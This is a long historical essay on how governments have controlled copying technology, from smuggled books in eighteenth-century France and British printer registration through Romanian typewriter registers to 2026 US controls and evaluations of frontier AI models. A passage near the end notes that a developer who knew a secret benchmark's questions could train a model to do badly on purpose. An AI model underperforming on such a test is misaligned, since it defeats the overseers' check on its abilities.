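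Taxes widened the gap in 1771, when the finance minister, the abbé Terray, put a heavy duty on paper but exempted exports. By one estimate, a ream of good French paper from the Auvergne then cost 11 livres in Paris and 8 in Switzerland.

### From a Swiss press to a French reader

The best evidence for this trade comes from the papers of the Société typographique de Neuchâtel, a publishing house that supplied France from 1769. Darnton spent much of his career studying them, and the historians Simon Burrows and Mark Curran later turned the publisher's accounts into a database of sales.

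Provincial booksellers ordered from the catalogues of Swiss publishers. The publishers printed one list under their own names, with Bibles, novels and works of natural history, some of them pirated. They also circulated a handwritten list of *livres philosophiques*, or "philosophical books", the trade's name for anything the police would seize. One such list includes Rousseau's *Social Contract*, the pornographic novel *Venus in the Cloister* and an attack on miracles.

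The publisher packed the order in bales of unbound sheets. Each bale weighed about fifty pounds and had the illegal sheets hidden among harmless ones, according to History Today's review of Robert Darnton's *A Literary Tour de France*.

The bale could then enter France in two ways. The cheaper way was by the main road, under a customs permit called an *acquit à caution*. Clerks at the border sealed the bale and issued the permit, and nobody could open the bale until it reached its destination. There an official bookseller was supposed to inspect the contents, sign the back of the permit and return it with the driver. A bookseller colluding with the publisher would sign the permit even though the books were forbidden, then either sell them or send them on towards Paris.

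The other way was over the mountains, where drivers took mules along the tracks of the Jura for 12 livres a quintal (a hundred pounds) and a stiff drink. Merchants on both sides of the border paid the drivers and bribed the customs officers. Some of these merchants guaranteed safe passage, which they called insurance. A. J. Revol, a dealer in Lyon, charged another 5 livres a quintal to get crates through the local guild. When the publisher complained about his bill, Revol replied that his men had crossed flooded rivers and had once forced customs officers at gunpoint to give back twelve bales.

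Beyond Lyon, wagon drivers used inns and warehouses as staging posts. Books for Paris usually went first to Versailles, where a widow named La Noue stored them, and pedlars then carried them into the city in small batches.

### What smuggling did to the price

An unsigned memorandum to the ministry, written after 1775, put the Swiss price at no more than one sou a sheet (there were twenty sous to the livre). It said that French publishers often made no profit even at two or three sous, because they had to pay for manuscripts and taxed paper. The writer was pleading for the French trade and may have exaggerated.

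The Swiss publisher would charge 20 sous for a book of twenty sheets, or 320 pages in octavo, the format with eight leaves to a sheet. A legal French edition would cost 40 to 60 sous. If a ream of 500 sheets weighed about twenty pounds, a quintal held 2,500 sheets, or 125 copies worth 125 livres. The mule driver and Revol together cost 17 livres a quintal, which adds less than 3 sous a copy, or about 14 per cent of the value of the goods, before bribes, ordinary carriage and the bookseller's profit. The smuggled copy would reach Lyon at about 23 sous, little more than half the lowest French price.

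At two sous a sheet, a quintal of books sold for 250 livres and cost about 142 livres to buy and bring in, so a dealer could lose two bales in five and still break even. A skilled worker in Paris earned about two livres a day, so the price difference between editions was roughly half a day's pay or more.

The same figures may explain why Terray's next measure failed. In September 1771 he put a duty of 60 livres a quintal on imported books in French and Latin, more than three times what the driver and Revol charged between them. The duty was easiest to collect from honest importers, and their trade with foreign publishers collapsed. Terray cut it to 20 livres within eleven weeks and to 6½ in 1773, and his successor abolished it in 1775.

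### How large was the illegal trade?

Darnton has suggested that most French books of the later eighteenth century may have been printed abroad. Burrows and his colleagues have found less evidence of a mass trade in the most dangerous titles. They and Darnton disagree most sharply over *libelles*, scandalous attacks on the court. In 1971 Darnton described Paris under Louis XVI as overflowing with them and thought they had destroyed respect for the monarchy. According to Seaward, Burrows has suggested that only one *libelle* against Marie-Antoinette circulated before 1789, and it devoted just two pages to her.

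Part of the gap comes from counting different things. History Today's *The Business of Books* separates pirated books, which were illegal only because a French publisher owned the rights, from books that were forbidden for what they said. A Swiss reprint of a respectable history counts toward Darnton's total but is not evidence of sedition. Darnton wrote that the Neuchâtel firm generally pirated "good, clean books", while its neighbour Fauche printed much worse ones.

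A reviewer for BSECS, in *French Book Trade database*, calls the database less comprehensive than its title suggests because it rests on the records of one firm. If that firm mostly avoided *libelles*, the database will make them look rare.

Darnton's high figure is plausible for foreign printing as a whole, since the price gap was wide and provincial dealers had few legal alternatives. Burrows has the better case on *libelles*. In the Bastille in 1789, revolutionaries found a large stock of attacks on the queen that the police had locked up, so many copies had presumably never reached readers.

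### The order of 12 June 1783

The police had kept those books off the market partly by buying them, which encouraged people to write more. In 1778 the government jailed Goupil, the inspector of the Paris book trade, for his involvement in *libelles*. Another inspector, Jacquet, then took money to suppress *libelles* abroad while secretly commissioning them, until the police arrested him in October 1781. In the spring of 1783 a police officer went to London to buy off a writer named Pelleport, who refused the officer's offers and threatened two more books.

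On 12 June 1783 the foreign minister, the comte de Vergennes, ordered the General Farm, the private company that collected customs duties, to send all imported books to the guild in Paris before they went anywhere else. A crate going from Geneva to Lyon had to travel to Paris and back. Vergennes issued the order himself, without a public edict or the usual legal formalities.

The booksellers of Lille protested within two weeks, and later reported that imports were rotting in the city's damp customs house. Dealers in Lyon said they had stopped importing. They had been bringing in 2,000 quintals a year, which at the weights assumed above is about 250,000 books of twenty sheets. The Neuchâtel firm sent an agent, J.-F. Bornand, to see what could be saved. Customs officers near Grenoble seized the books in his trunk, and he concluded that the firm would have to give up on France.

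The firm's accounts support his view. Seaward, using the database, finds that by January 1784 it was sending hardly anything to Geneva, whose dealers had passed its books on to France. In 1785 and 1786 it sent about 2,500 books to western France and almost none to the other provinces. The order did not cause all of this, because unpaid bills were also ruining the business, which had a deficit of 75,000 livres by August 1785. But Fauche and the printers in Lausanne also produced less. A once busy press at Bouillon, in the Ardennes, published only about twenty books between 1784 and 1793.

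Some booksellers obtained exemptions from the order, and Jean-André Périsse-Duluc of Lyon listed eleven ways to evade it, though he was trying to persuade the government that the order was useless. In November 1785 the government exempted books that were only crossing France on their way to another country. The mountain tracks also stayed open, but mules could not carry enough to replace the wagonloads on the main roads.

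The order of June 1783 worked better than earlier measures because it changed who signed the permit. Until then, the inspector could be the dealer who had ordered the illegal books. Now the crates went to Paris guildsmen, who lost sales to pirated copies and had no wish to help their provincial rivals. The writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier thought the order's real aim was money and *libelles* were the pretext. Seaward disagrees, because Vergennes kept the order in force after he learned how badly it was hurting French provincial trade.

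That trade suffered badly because legal dealers, like the smugglers, lost their exchanges with foreign publishers. Darnton thinks the order may also have pushed some foreign pirates into riskier books. The Neuchâtel firm seems to have sold more *libelles* after 1783 than before, though its business was much smaller by then. The number of legal titles also reached a low point in 1783, but that slump had begun around 1774.

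The order had no effect on pamphlets printed inside France. In July 1788 the chief minister, Loménie de Brienne, asked the public for its views on how the Estates-General should meet, and authors and printers responded in huge numbers. The revolutionaries then freed the press and abolished the guild, and Paris had no limit on the number of printers until Napoleon brought back licences in 1810.

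## Registering presses, typewriters and copying machines, 1799 to the present

The French Revolution, which freed the press in France, alarmed ministers in London. The *Newspaper Publication Act* of 1798 required the owners, printers and publishers of newspapers to swear to their names and addresses or risk a £100 penalty. On 12 July 1799 Parliament passed an act extending registration to the whole printing trade. The act also outlawed the London Corresponding Society, the United Irishmen and other radical clubs, according to Justin Croft's *An Act for the more effectual Suppression of Societies established*, a bookseller's description of an original copy.

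In the preamble to the rules on printing, Parliament complained that many printers, though already answerable in law for what they printed, had escaped by working in secret. It wanted the authorities to know "by whom any such papers shall be printed", but it did not bring back licensers. The quotation is from the act, as reproduced in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

### What the act of 1799 required

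The act combined four rules. Most of their later history is in *Laws relating to printers*, a Victorian summary, and in the *Newspapers, Printers, and Reading Rooms Repeal Act 1869*, part of which is still law.

| Rule in 1799 | Level | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners register presses and type with the clerk of the peace, a county official | Artifact | Ended in 1869 |
| Type founders and press makers register, and keep a list of their buyers | Actor | Ended in 1869 |
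| Printers put their name and address on the first and last leaf | Artifact, to identify the actor | Still in force, for the first or last leaf |
| Printers keep a copy of each paid job for six months, marked with the customer's name and address | Actor | Still in force |

These rules were meant to let a magistrate trace a pamphlet to the person who had ordered it. The imprint identified the printer, and the printer's marked copy identified the customer. The founders' lists would show who had bought type. The clerk of the peace recorded presses but did not decide who could own one, so an honest printer could open a shop without anyone's approval.

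### Informers and handbills

The penalty for a missing imprint was £20 a copy, and half of it went to the informer. In March 1811 printers and booksellers petitioned Parliament about the penalty's effects. A handbill describing stolen goods might have to be ready within hours, in a run of 250 to 5,000 copies, so forgetting the imprint could cost the printer between £5,000 and £100,000. Magistrates could not reduce the penalty, printers could not appeal to a higher court, and informers who lost a case paid no costs. One printer had faced a long prosecution for leaving out the word "London" after the name of a well-known street.

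The petitioners said that every prosecution for a missing imprint had concerned innocent or useful printing. They reasoned that someone printing sedition would take care not to be found, while someone printing a harmless handbill would not think about the law. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but ministers could have contradicted them by naming one seditious case.

Even if the claim was true, it does not prove that the act failed. Some printers may have given up seditious work because they could no longer do it anonymously. Prosecutors who found a seditious printer may also have preferred to charge him with libel, which carried more disgrace and a prison sentence. But the claim suggests that informers earned their money from careless printers. Parliament had set the same reward for reporting a lost-property notice as for reporting a call to revolution, and lost-property notices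 were much easier to find.

Parliament gradually removed that incentive. In 1811 it exempted banknotes, legal papers and various commercial documents from the imprint rule. In 1839 it cut the penalty to at most £5 a copy, stopped certain cases already under way, and allowed new ones only in the name of the government's law officers. In 1846 it extended this last restriction to the act's other fines.

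Printers also had a commercial reason to comply, even without inspections. According to *Acts of Parliament relating to printers*, a printer who broke the rules could not recover his expenses, so a customer could take the work and refuse to pay.

### Did tracing printers work better than licensing texts?

Printers had often ignored the old licensing rule, but they clearly followed the imprint rule as a routine, and it had a lasting effect on the look of British books. Compliance took one line of type and caused no delay, so a lawful printer had little reason to leave the line out.

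The rule did less to stop people who were willing to be punished, such as Henry Hetherington, who put his name on the unstamped *Poor Man's Guardian*. The register of presses relied on printers to declare their own, so those who wanted to hide could stay off it, and a second-hand press could change owners without appearing in any founder's list.

The newspaper act of 1836 required a more detailed declaration, which covered the paper's title, the buildings where it was printed and sold, and its printer, publisher and main owners. The penalty for publishing without one was £50 a day. The act also let anyone suing for libel make a newspaper reveal who was behind it. In 1869 Parliament ended the declarations and the registration of presses but kept this right. By then tracing a publisher had become useful for ordinary lawsuits, and a list of presses did little to help.

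### Napoleon's licensed printers

A few weeks after Austerlitz in December 1805, Napoleon announced in the official newspaper that France had no censorship. A Victorian article reproduced by Dickens Journals Online contrasts this with his decree of 5 February 1810, which restored censorship. The decree also limited Paris to 60 printers, and a second decree a year later raised the limit to 80. This was more than twice the royal quota of 36, but many shops that had opened since the revolution still had to close.

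Every remaining French printer needed a *brevet*, a personal licence from the government. The University of Utah has one that the interior ministry issued in the emperor's name to Jean Justin Etienne Barnier in April 1858. Barnier needed a minister's approval, whereas a British printer that year only had to tell the county clerk that he owned a press. Under a law of 1814, Barnier could also lose his licence if a court convicted him of breaking the press laws.

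The licence outlived Napoleon by decades, partly because printers came to regard it as property. Delalain, a Paris printer, collected documents on the question in *Historique de la propriété des brevets d'imprimeur* (1869), which he dedicated to his colleagues. The earliest include an 1811 decree on compensation for the Paris printers whose shops the government had closed. When the liberal politician Benjamin Constant proposed freeing the trade in 1830, another deputy proposed an amendment to make newcomers compensate the existing printers. The deputies rejected the amendment, but the licences stayed. Reformers tried again in 1848 and 1851, and deputies were still proposing compensation in 1868. The new republican government abolished the licence in September 1870, days after the fall of Napoleon III.

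The licence was almost certainly worth something, since printers spent forty years asking for compensation. Its value suggests that the limit kept competitors out and probably kept prices up, though we can't tell by how much. The effect on output is harder to judge, because the limit applied to printers, as the royal quota had, and a licensed shop could buy faster machines. By 1814 a steam press in London was printing about 1,100 sheets an hour, five times the rate of a hand press. As under the kings, the limit may have affected what shops were willing to print more than how much they printed.

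### Typewriters in Romania

In the twentieth century, communist governments applied similar rules to much smaller machines. In July 1950, Romania's government ordered owners of typewriters and duplicators to register them with the militia (the police). According to an unevaluated CIA report, *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950), officials wanted to find and confiscate machines belonging to people they did not trust, and hoped this would stop anti-government leaflets and insulting letters to party officials.

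Nicolae Ceaușescu's government issued a new decree in 1983, which suggests that the first had lapsed or had not been enough. The new decree took effect on 28 April, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*, and its stated purpose was again to prevent anti-communist leaflets. Romania's Ministry of Domestic Affairs (1983) issued detailed instructions in May, in *Rules for Registration of Typewriters, Copiers*.

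These instructions dealt mainly with state enterprises and other organisations. Each year they had to type a sample of every letter, figure and symbol on every machine they owned. The employee in charge of secret documents kept the samples for five years. If a machine moved to another office, its samples went with it. Typewriters differ slightly in the shape and alignment of their letters, so the police could compare a leaflet with the samples and perhaps identify the machine that typed it.

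The ministry had anticipated ways people might evade this system. Repair shops could accept only registered machines and had to record which letter they had repaired, because a new letter would not match the old sample. When an organisation scrapped a typewriter, a militia officer took away the metal arms that carried the letters. Organisations had to report a missing machine within 24 hours. They also had to keep records of their stamps, rubber letters and printing pastes, which people might use instead of a typewriter.

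Private owners had to take their machines to the police every year, according to a 1980s account published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. The Associated Press's *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014) adds that owners had to explain why they needed one, and that shops did not sell typewriters. The claim about shops may be slightly exaggerated, since the ministry's forms allowed second-hand sales through consignment shops, though a private buyer needed a letter from the militia certifying that they could buy one.

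The police could use that letter to refuse people permits as well as to trace them. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe's *Typewriters Declared "Deadly Weapons"* (1983) reported that people the police considered enemies of the regime got no permit and lost their machines without compensation. The magazine was for Hungarian émigrés and fiercely hostile to Ceaușescu, but its account fits the purpose that the American report had described in 1950. Romania thus combined a register like Britain's with something close to the personal licence required under Napoleon.

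The yearly sample was also harder to evade than the British imprint, because a typist could not easily hide a machine's crooked letters the way a printer could leave his name off a pamphlet. But the police first had to find the leaflet, and a match identified only the machine, which several people in an office might have used.

Romania had less underground literature than other communist countries. Radio Romania International's *The underground press in communist Romania* attributes this mainly to the country's political police, the most repressive in the region, and describes the typewriter register as one of their tools. The register probably frightened some owners, but informers and prison sentences would have frightened them anyway. No comparable country had the same police without the register, so it is hard to tell how much difference the register itself made.

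### Soviet photocopiers and typed books

Soviet officials concentrated on copying machines. *Putin can't stop the internet* gives a second-hand account of the country's first photocopier, which a physicist named Fridkin built for his institute. Colleagues came every day to copy articles from foreign journals. After two years a KGB officer had the machine smashed and told Fridkin that his visitors might copy prohibited material.

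Later machines came from the West, and offices kept them locked up. In 1987, a reporter who had worked at a Soviet newspaper described its six Xerox machines in The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits*. They stood in a back office, and anyone who wanted a copy needed a signature from a senior editor, who first looked through the material. The reporter got around this rule several times by smiling at the clerks, and other staff went into the locked room after hours. When the government began to allow private co-operatives in the late 1980s, it still barred them from making copying equipment, according to a list in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Proscribed Areas of Cooperative Activity*.

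With photocopiers locked up, people still had typewriters, which were slow but good enough. Authors typed forbidden works with carbon paper between the sheets and passed the copies on, and readers typed more from the copies they received. People called this literature *samizdat*, "self-published".

The sixteen-page pamphlet of 24,000 characters took a hand-press printer four and a half days. A typist working at 200 characters a minute would finish it in two hours. Suppose carbon paper gives five readable copies, and one reader of each copy types it again. Three rounds would produce 5, 25 and 125 copies, or 155 from 31 typings. A press would produce a thousand copies more cheaply, but it would keep the printer at work in one place for days. Each typist would work for only two hours, and the police would have to find nearly everyone involved to stop the text.

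Controlling copiers therefore kept editions small and made copying tedious, but it could not suppress a work if people cared enough to type it out.

### Machines that refuse to copy money

Central banks had the much narrower aim of stopping banknote forgery. Colour copiers and scanners were making it easier, so in the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up a study group on the problem, according to the trade paper Currency News. In May 2000 their governors authorised work on a system to deter people from using personal computers to counterfeit notes. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group now runs the system, and its *About CBCDG* lists 36 central banks and note-printing authorities as members.

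The system relies on marks in the banknote. Designers embed a digital watermark in the note's artwork. Software can detect this pattern, but people do not notice it. Many notes also carry a pattern of small rings that colour copiers can detect. The copier or program checks each image for a mark and blocks the image if it finds one, whether or not the user is a forger.

The group gave its software to manufacturers free of charge, and they adopted it voluntarily. They received the code in sealed form and could not see how it worked. According to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004), the software appeared in the image editor Adobe Photoshop CS in October 2003 and blocked users from opening pictures of currency. Adobe was not the first company to include it, but confidentiality agreements prevented the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, from saying how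 many others had.

This control was built into the copiers and software themselves, and it was easier than controlling a press for three reasons. Central banks design the notes, so they can put a mark on everything they want to protect. No licenser could have marked a seditious pamphlet before its author wrote it, and AI developers who train models to refuse harmful requests also have no such mark to look for. A banknote design stays in use for years, and a small number of companies make most of the world's copiers and image software.

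Honest users lose very little, because few of them need to copy money. The central banks say in their *Frequently Asked Questions* that users notice no difference in performance and that independent tests found no effect on privacy. Some artists and designers objected because they had lawful reasons to use pictures of currency. But they were few, and none had to give up a trade, as the Paris printers who were shut down had.

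The evidence that the system reduces counterfeiting is thin. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says that levels of counterfeit currency "remain low", but that does not show they were higher before the system or would be higher without it. Central banks were also adding holograms and other features that are hard to copy. A professional forger can use a printing press or software without the detector. The system most plausibly deters people who would try to copy a few notes at home, because they have little to gain and a little extra trouble may put them off.

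### Dots that identify the printer

As another measure against forgery, many colour laser printers add a grid of tiny, almost invisible yellow dots to each page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, worked out the code on one Xerox model and found that it gave the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The dots work like an imprint that the printer's owner does not choose to add and may not know about.

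Unlike the banknote detector, the dots affect every document. They can help investigators trace a forged note, but they also mark an anonymous complaint or a leaked report. Investigators can connect a serial number to a person only if someone recorded who bought or used the machine, so tracing depends on the same kind of list that British type founders had to keep.

In 2017 the American contractor Reality Winner sent a secret intelligence report to a news website, and outside experts later found the printer's tracking dots in the copy the site published. The investigators' account in court relied on other evidence. The intelligence agency's records listed six people who had printed the report, and one of them, Winner, had been in email contact with the website from her work computer.

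## Controls on AI models themselves, 2023 to 2026

Copier makers had to recognise only one kind of image, a banknote. General-purpose AI models have so many uses that officials who want to control them must first decide which uses to worry about. Since 2023, officials have tried several forms of model-level control, meaning rules on whether or how a company may train, release or export a particular model.

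### What a rule on a model can require

The mildest rules require only that a model be tested before release. Testers try to get dangerous help from it, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and record how much it gives them. The developer can then release the model whatever the result. Under an approval rule, the developer has to wait for an official's decision. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares approval with the American systems for certifying aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. In its scheme, officials could step in before a company trains a model, before it publishes the weights or before it sells access over the internet.

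A model's weights are the numbers set in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and run the model there for customers. A rule on publishing weights determines whether a developer can release an open-weight model. An export rule requires a government licence before foreigners can have the weights or, on a broader reading, even use the model.

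Since August 2023, China has required a form of approval for chatbots that could influence public opinion. Companies must pass a security assessment and register these chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public. In the United States and the European Union (EU), lawmakers focused on the largest models.

### How computing power singles out a model

To identify those models, most of the early rules used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. A common estimate is

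*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.*

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computers do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the weights. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Training one with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴. The EU's main threshold, 10²⁵, falls between the two.

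| Measure | Threshold (operations) | What followed from crossing it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's AI order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶, and a training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, means of shutting the model down, yearly audits | The governor vetoed it |
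| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties | In force |
| EU guidelines, 2025 | 10²³ | The model probably counts as general-purpose | In use |

A developer can work out the figure before training starts, and two engineers should get roughly the same answer. The threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford training runs of this size.

But compute is only a stand-in for danger. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take 10²⁵ in 2026 and half of that in 2027, which is below the EU's threshold. Developers can also improve a model without using more compute to train it, by training it on a larger model's answers (distillation) or letting it do more computing while it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan had such changes in mind when they argued for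 rules on companies instead. Lawmakers could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then cover many harmless models as well.

### The licensing proposals of 2023 and SB 1047

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of ability. That September two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed an independent body to run such a system. Critics replied that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead. Congress did not pass a licensing law.

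California came closer with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that passed the legislature in August 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It would also have required them to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, but not to get a licence.

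Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. The first objection applies to any compute threshold. The second is an argument for controlling deployers and users. California and other states have since given that approach more attention.

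### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must keep technical documentation and give businesses that build on the model the information they need. The developer must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Act exempts developers of free, open-source models from the first two duties unless the models pose a systemic risk.

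The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold. The developer must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

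These rules are about models, although companies have to carry them out. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need permission to release a model, so the Commission may learn of a problem only after customers have it.

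### Order 14409 and the voluntary review

American policy changed in 2026 largely because of Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking that the AI company Anthropic announced in April. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model".

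The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who would use it early. Under the order's wording, this access comes before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, which may be some time before public release. Some news reports instead describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

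The order sets no compute threshold. A test of a model's capabilities can cover small models that a size threshold would miss, but a developer cannot calculate its own score on a secret test.

The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The president probably had little choice, since he would have needed an existing statute or a new one to make the system compulsory, as the law and policy site Just Security points out. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order nevertheless created the main thing an approval system would need, a government test for dangerous models.

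### Eighteen days of export controls

By June Anthropic was offering its newest technology as Mythos, which only selected users could have, and as Fable, which was designed for general use. Fortune (2026) describes Fable as a version of Mythos with the same underlying capabilities and more safeguards.

On 12 June, ten days after the president's order, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

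The Commerce Department had used what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence without publishing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies several ways in which this letter was new:

- Earlier controls had covered a model's weights or source code, whereas this one covered the model itself.
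- The department treated remote use as an export, although its published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software.
- One of the two legal grounds concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied to foreigners from every country.

Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought the department did not already have it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

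On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. More than a hundred American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Fortune. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after the department lifted all the controls.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The government had thus replaced controls on two models with commitments from their developer.

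### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release its own new model, GPT-5.6, during the same weeks. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to release the model first to a small group of partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

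OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default", saying it kept good tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The government then approved a wider launch, and OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

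The delay lasted less than two weeks. No published order required it, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products overnight.

### A framework that nobody outside could read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Officials would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. 高 (2026) writes in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a Chinese business report on the meeting, that participants were still discussing whether they needed another session to settle the details.

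Five Democratic senators had written to the White House before the meeting asking for the standards it used to assess models and the basis for the controls on Anthropic. In September a coalition of groups from left and right called for publication. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, so the big companies knew rules that their smaller competitors did not.

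Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the records and received 132 pages. The AI researcher Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

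### Licensing without written rules

Dean Ball, who had argued with a co-author for regulating companies instead of models, thought from the start that the voluntary programme would amount to compulsory licensing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, he concluded that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the government.

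Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The government set a secret standard, chose the first users and approved the date of public release. Its treatment of Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused. The Defense Department had also been trying since February to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, so Conner saw little reason to trust the government's motives.

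He also describes how a president could abuse the system. For example, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a rival that the president's family had invested in. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, but he argues that nobody outside could find out if it did.

Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory even without threats. A company has to take part to learn whether its model is covered, because the benchmark is secret. If it stays out, it also loses its say over which customers get early access. Developers could instead ignore the framework, but Reddy thinks this is unlikely after June.

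Ball and Conner are persuasive about June and July. Anthropic literally needed a licence, and OpenAI waited for government approval. It is less clear how far this continued after July, because the framework was secret and outsiders could not tell a company that had passed a review from one that had never submitted its model.

### The government's security case

The government was concerned that a powerful hacking tool could reach hostile states or criminals. It had learned of a possible weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and officials cited possible misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia. On 30 June, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Mayer Brown thinks the public record supports the concern about foreign military intelligence, but not necessarily a rule covering every foreigner.

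Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the weakness was narrow, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer could make safeguards perfect, so recalling models for faults of this kind would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

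Outsiders cannot settle this, because the government gave Anthropic its evidence only verbally and has not published it. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in playing down the weakness. The department restored access after 18 days, which suggests that it came to see the danger as manageable. The first decision may still have been reasonable, since officials probably knew less on 12 June.

The government's stronger argument is the need for speed. A hosted model can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, and Congress had passed no law for such an emergency. The government also has a good reason to keep the benchmark's questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on purpose. But it could publish the procedure, including who decides, how long they have and how a company can appeal, without revealing the questions.

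Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, as long as the government discloses the restriction, courts can review it and, perhaps, Congress can overrule it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also favours a statute, because a later president can undo an executive measure as easily as this one made it.

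### Would American courts allow a licence for a model?

A licensing law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, as John Locke was in the 1690s. Much depends on whether an AI model counts as speech, which the Supreme Court has never decided.

Mark and Scher think First Amendment protection differs from one part of a model to another. It probably covers training algorithms, because engineers write them in a form that other people read and discuss. It probably does not cover the weights, because they are instructions to a machine and nobody reads them number by number. This distinction comes largely from *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program, in which judges protected source code that its author used to communicate with other researchers. The ruling does not bind other courts. The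 First Amendment probably protects a model's answers as the speech of the person using it, not of the model.

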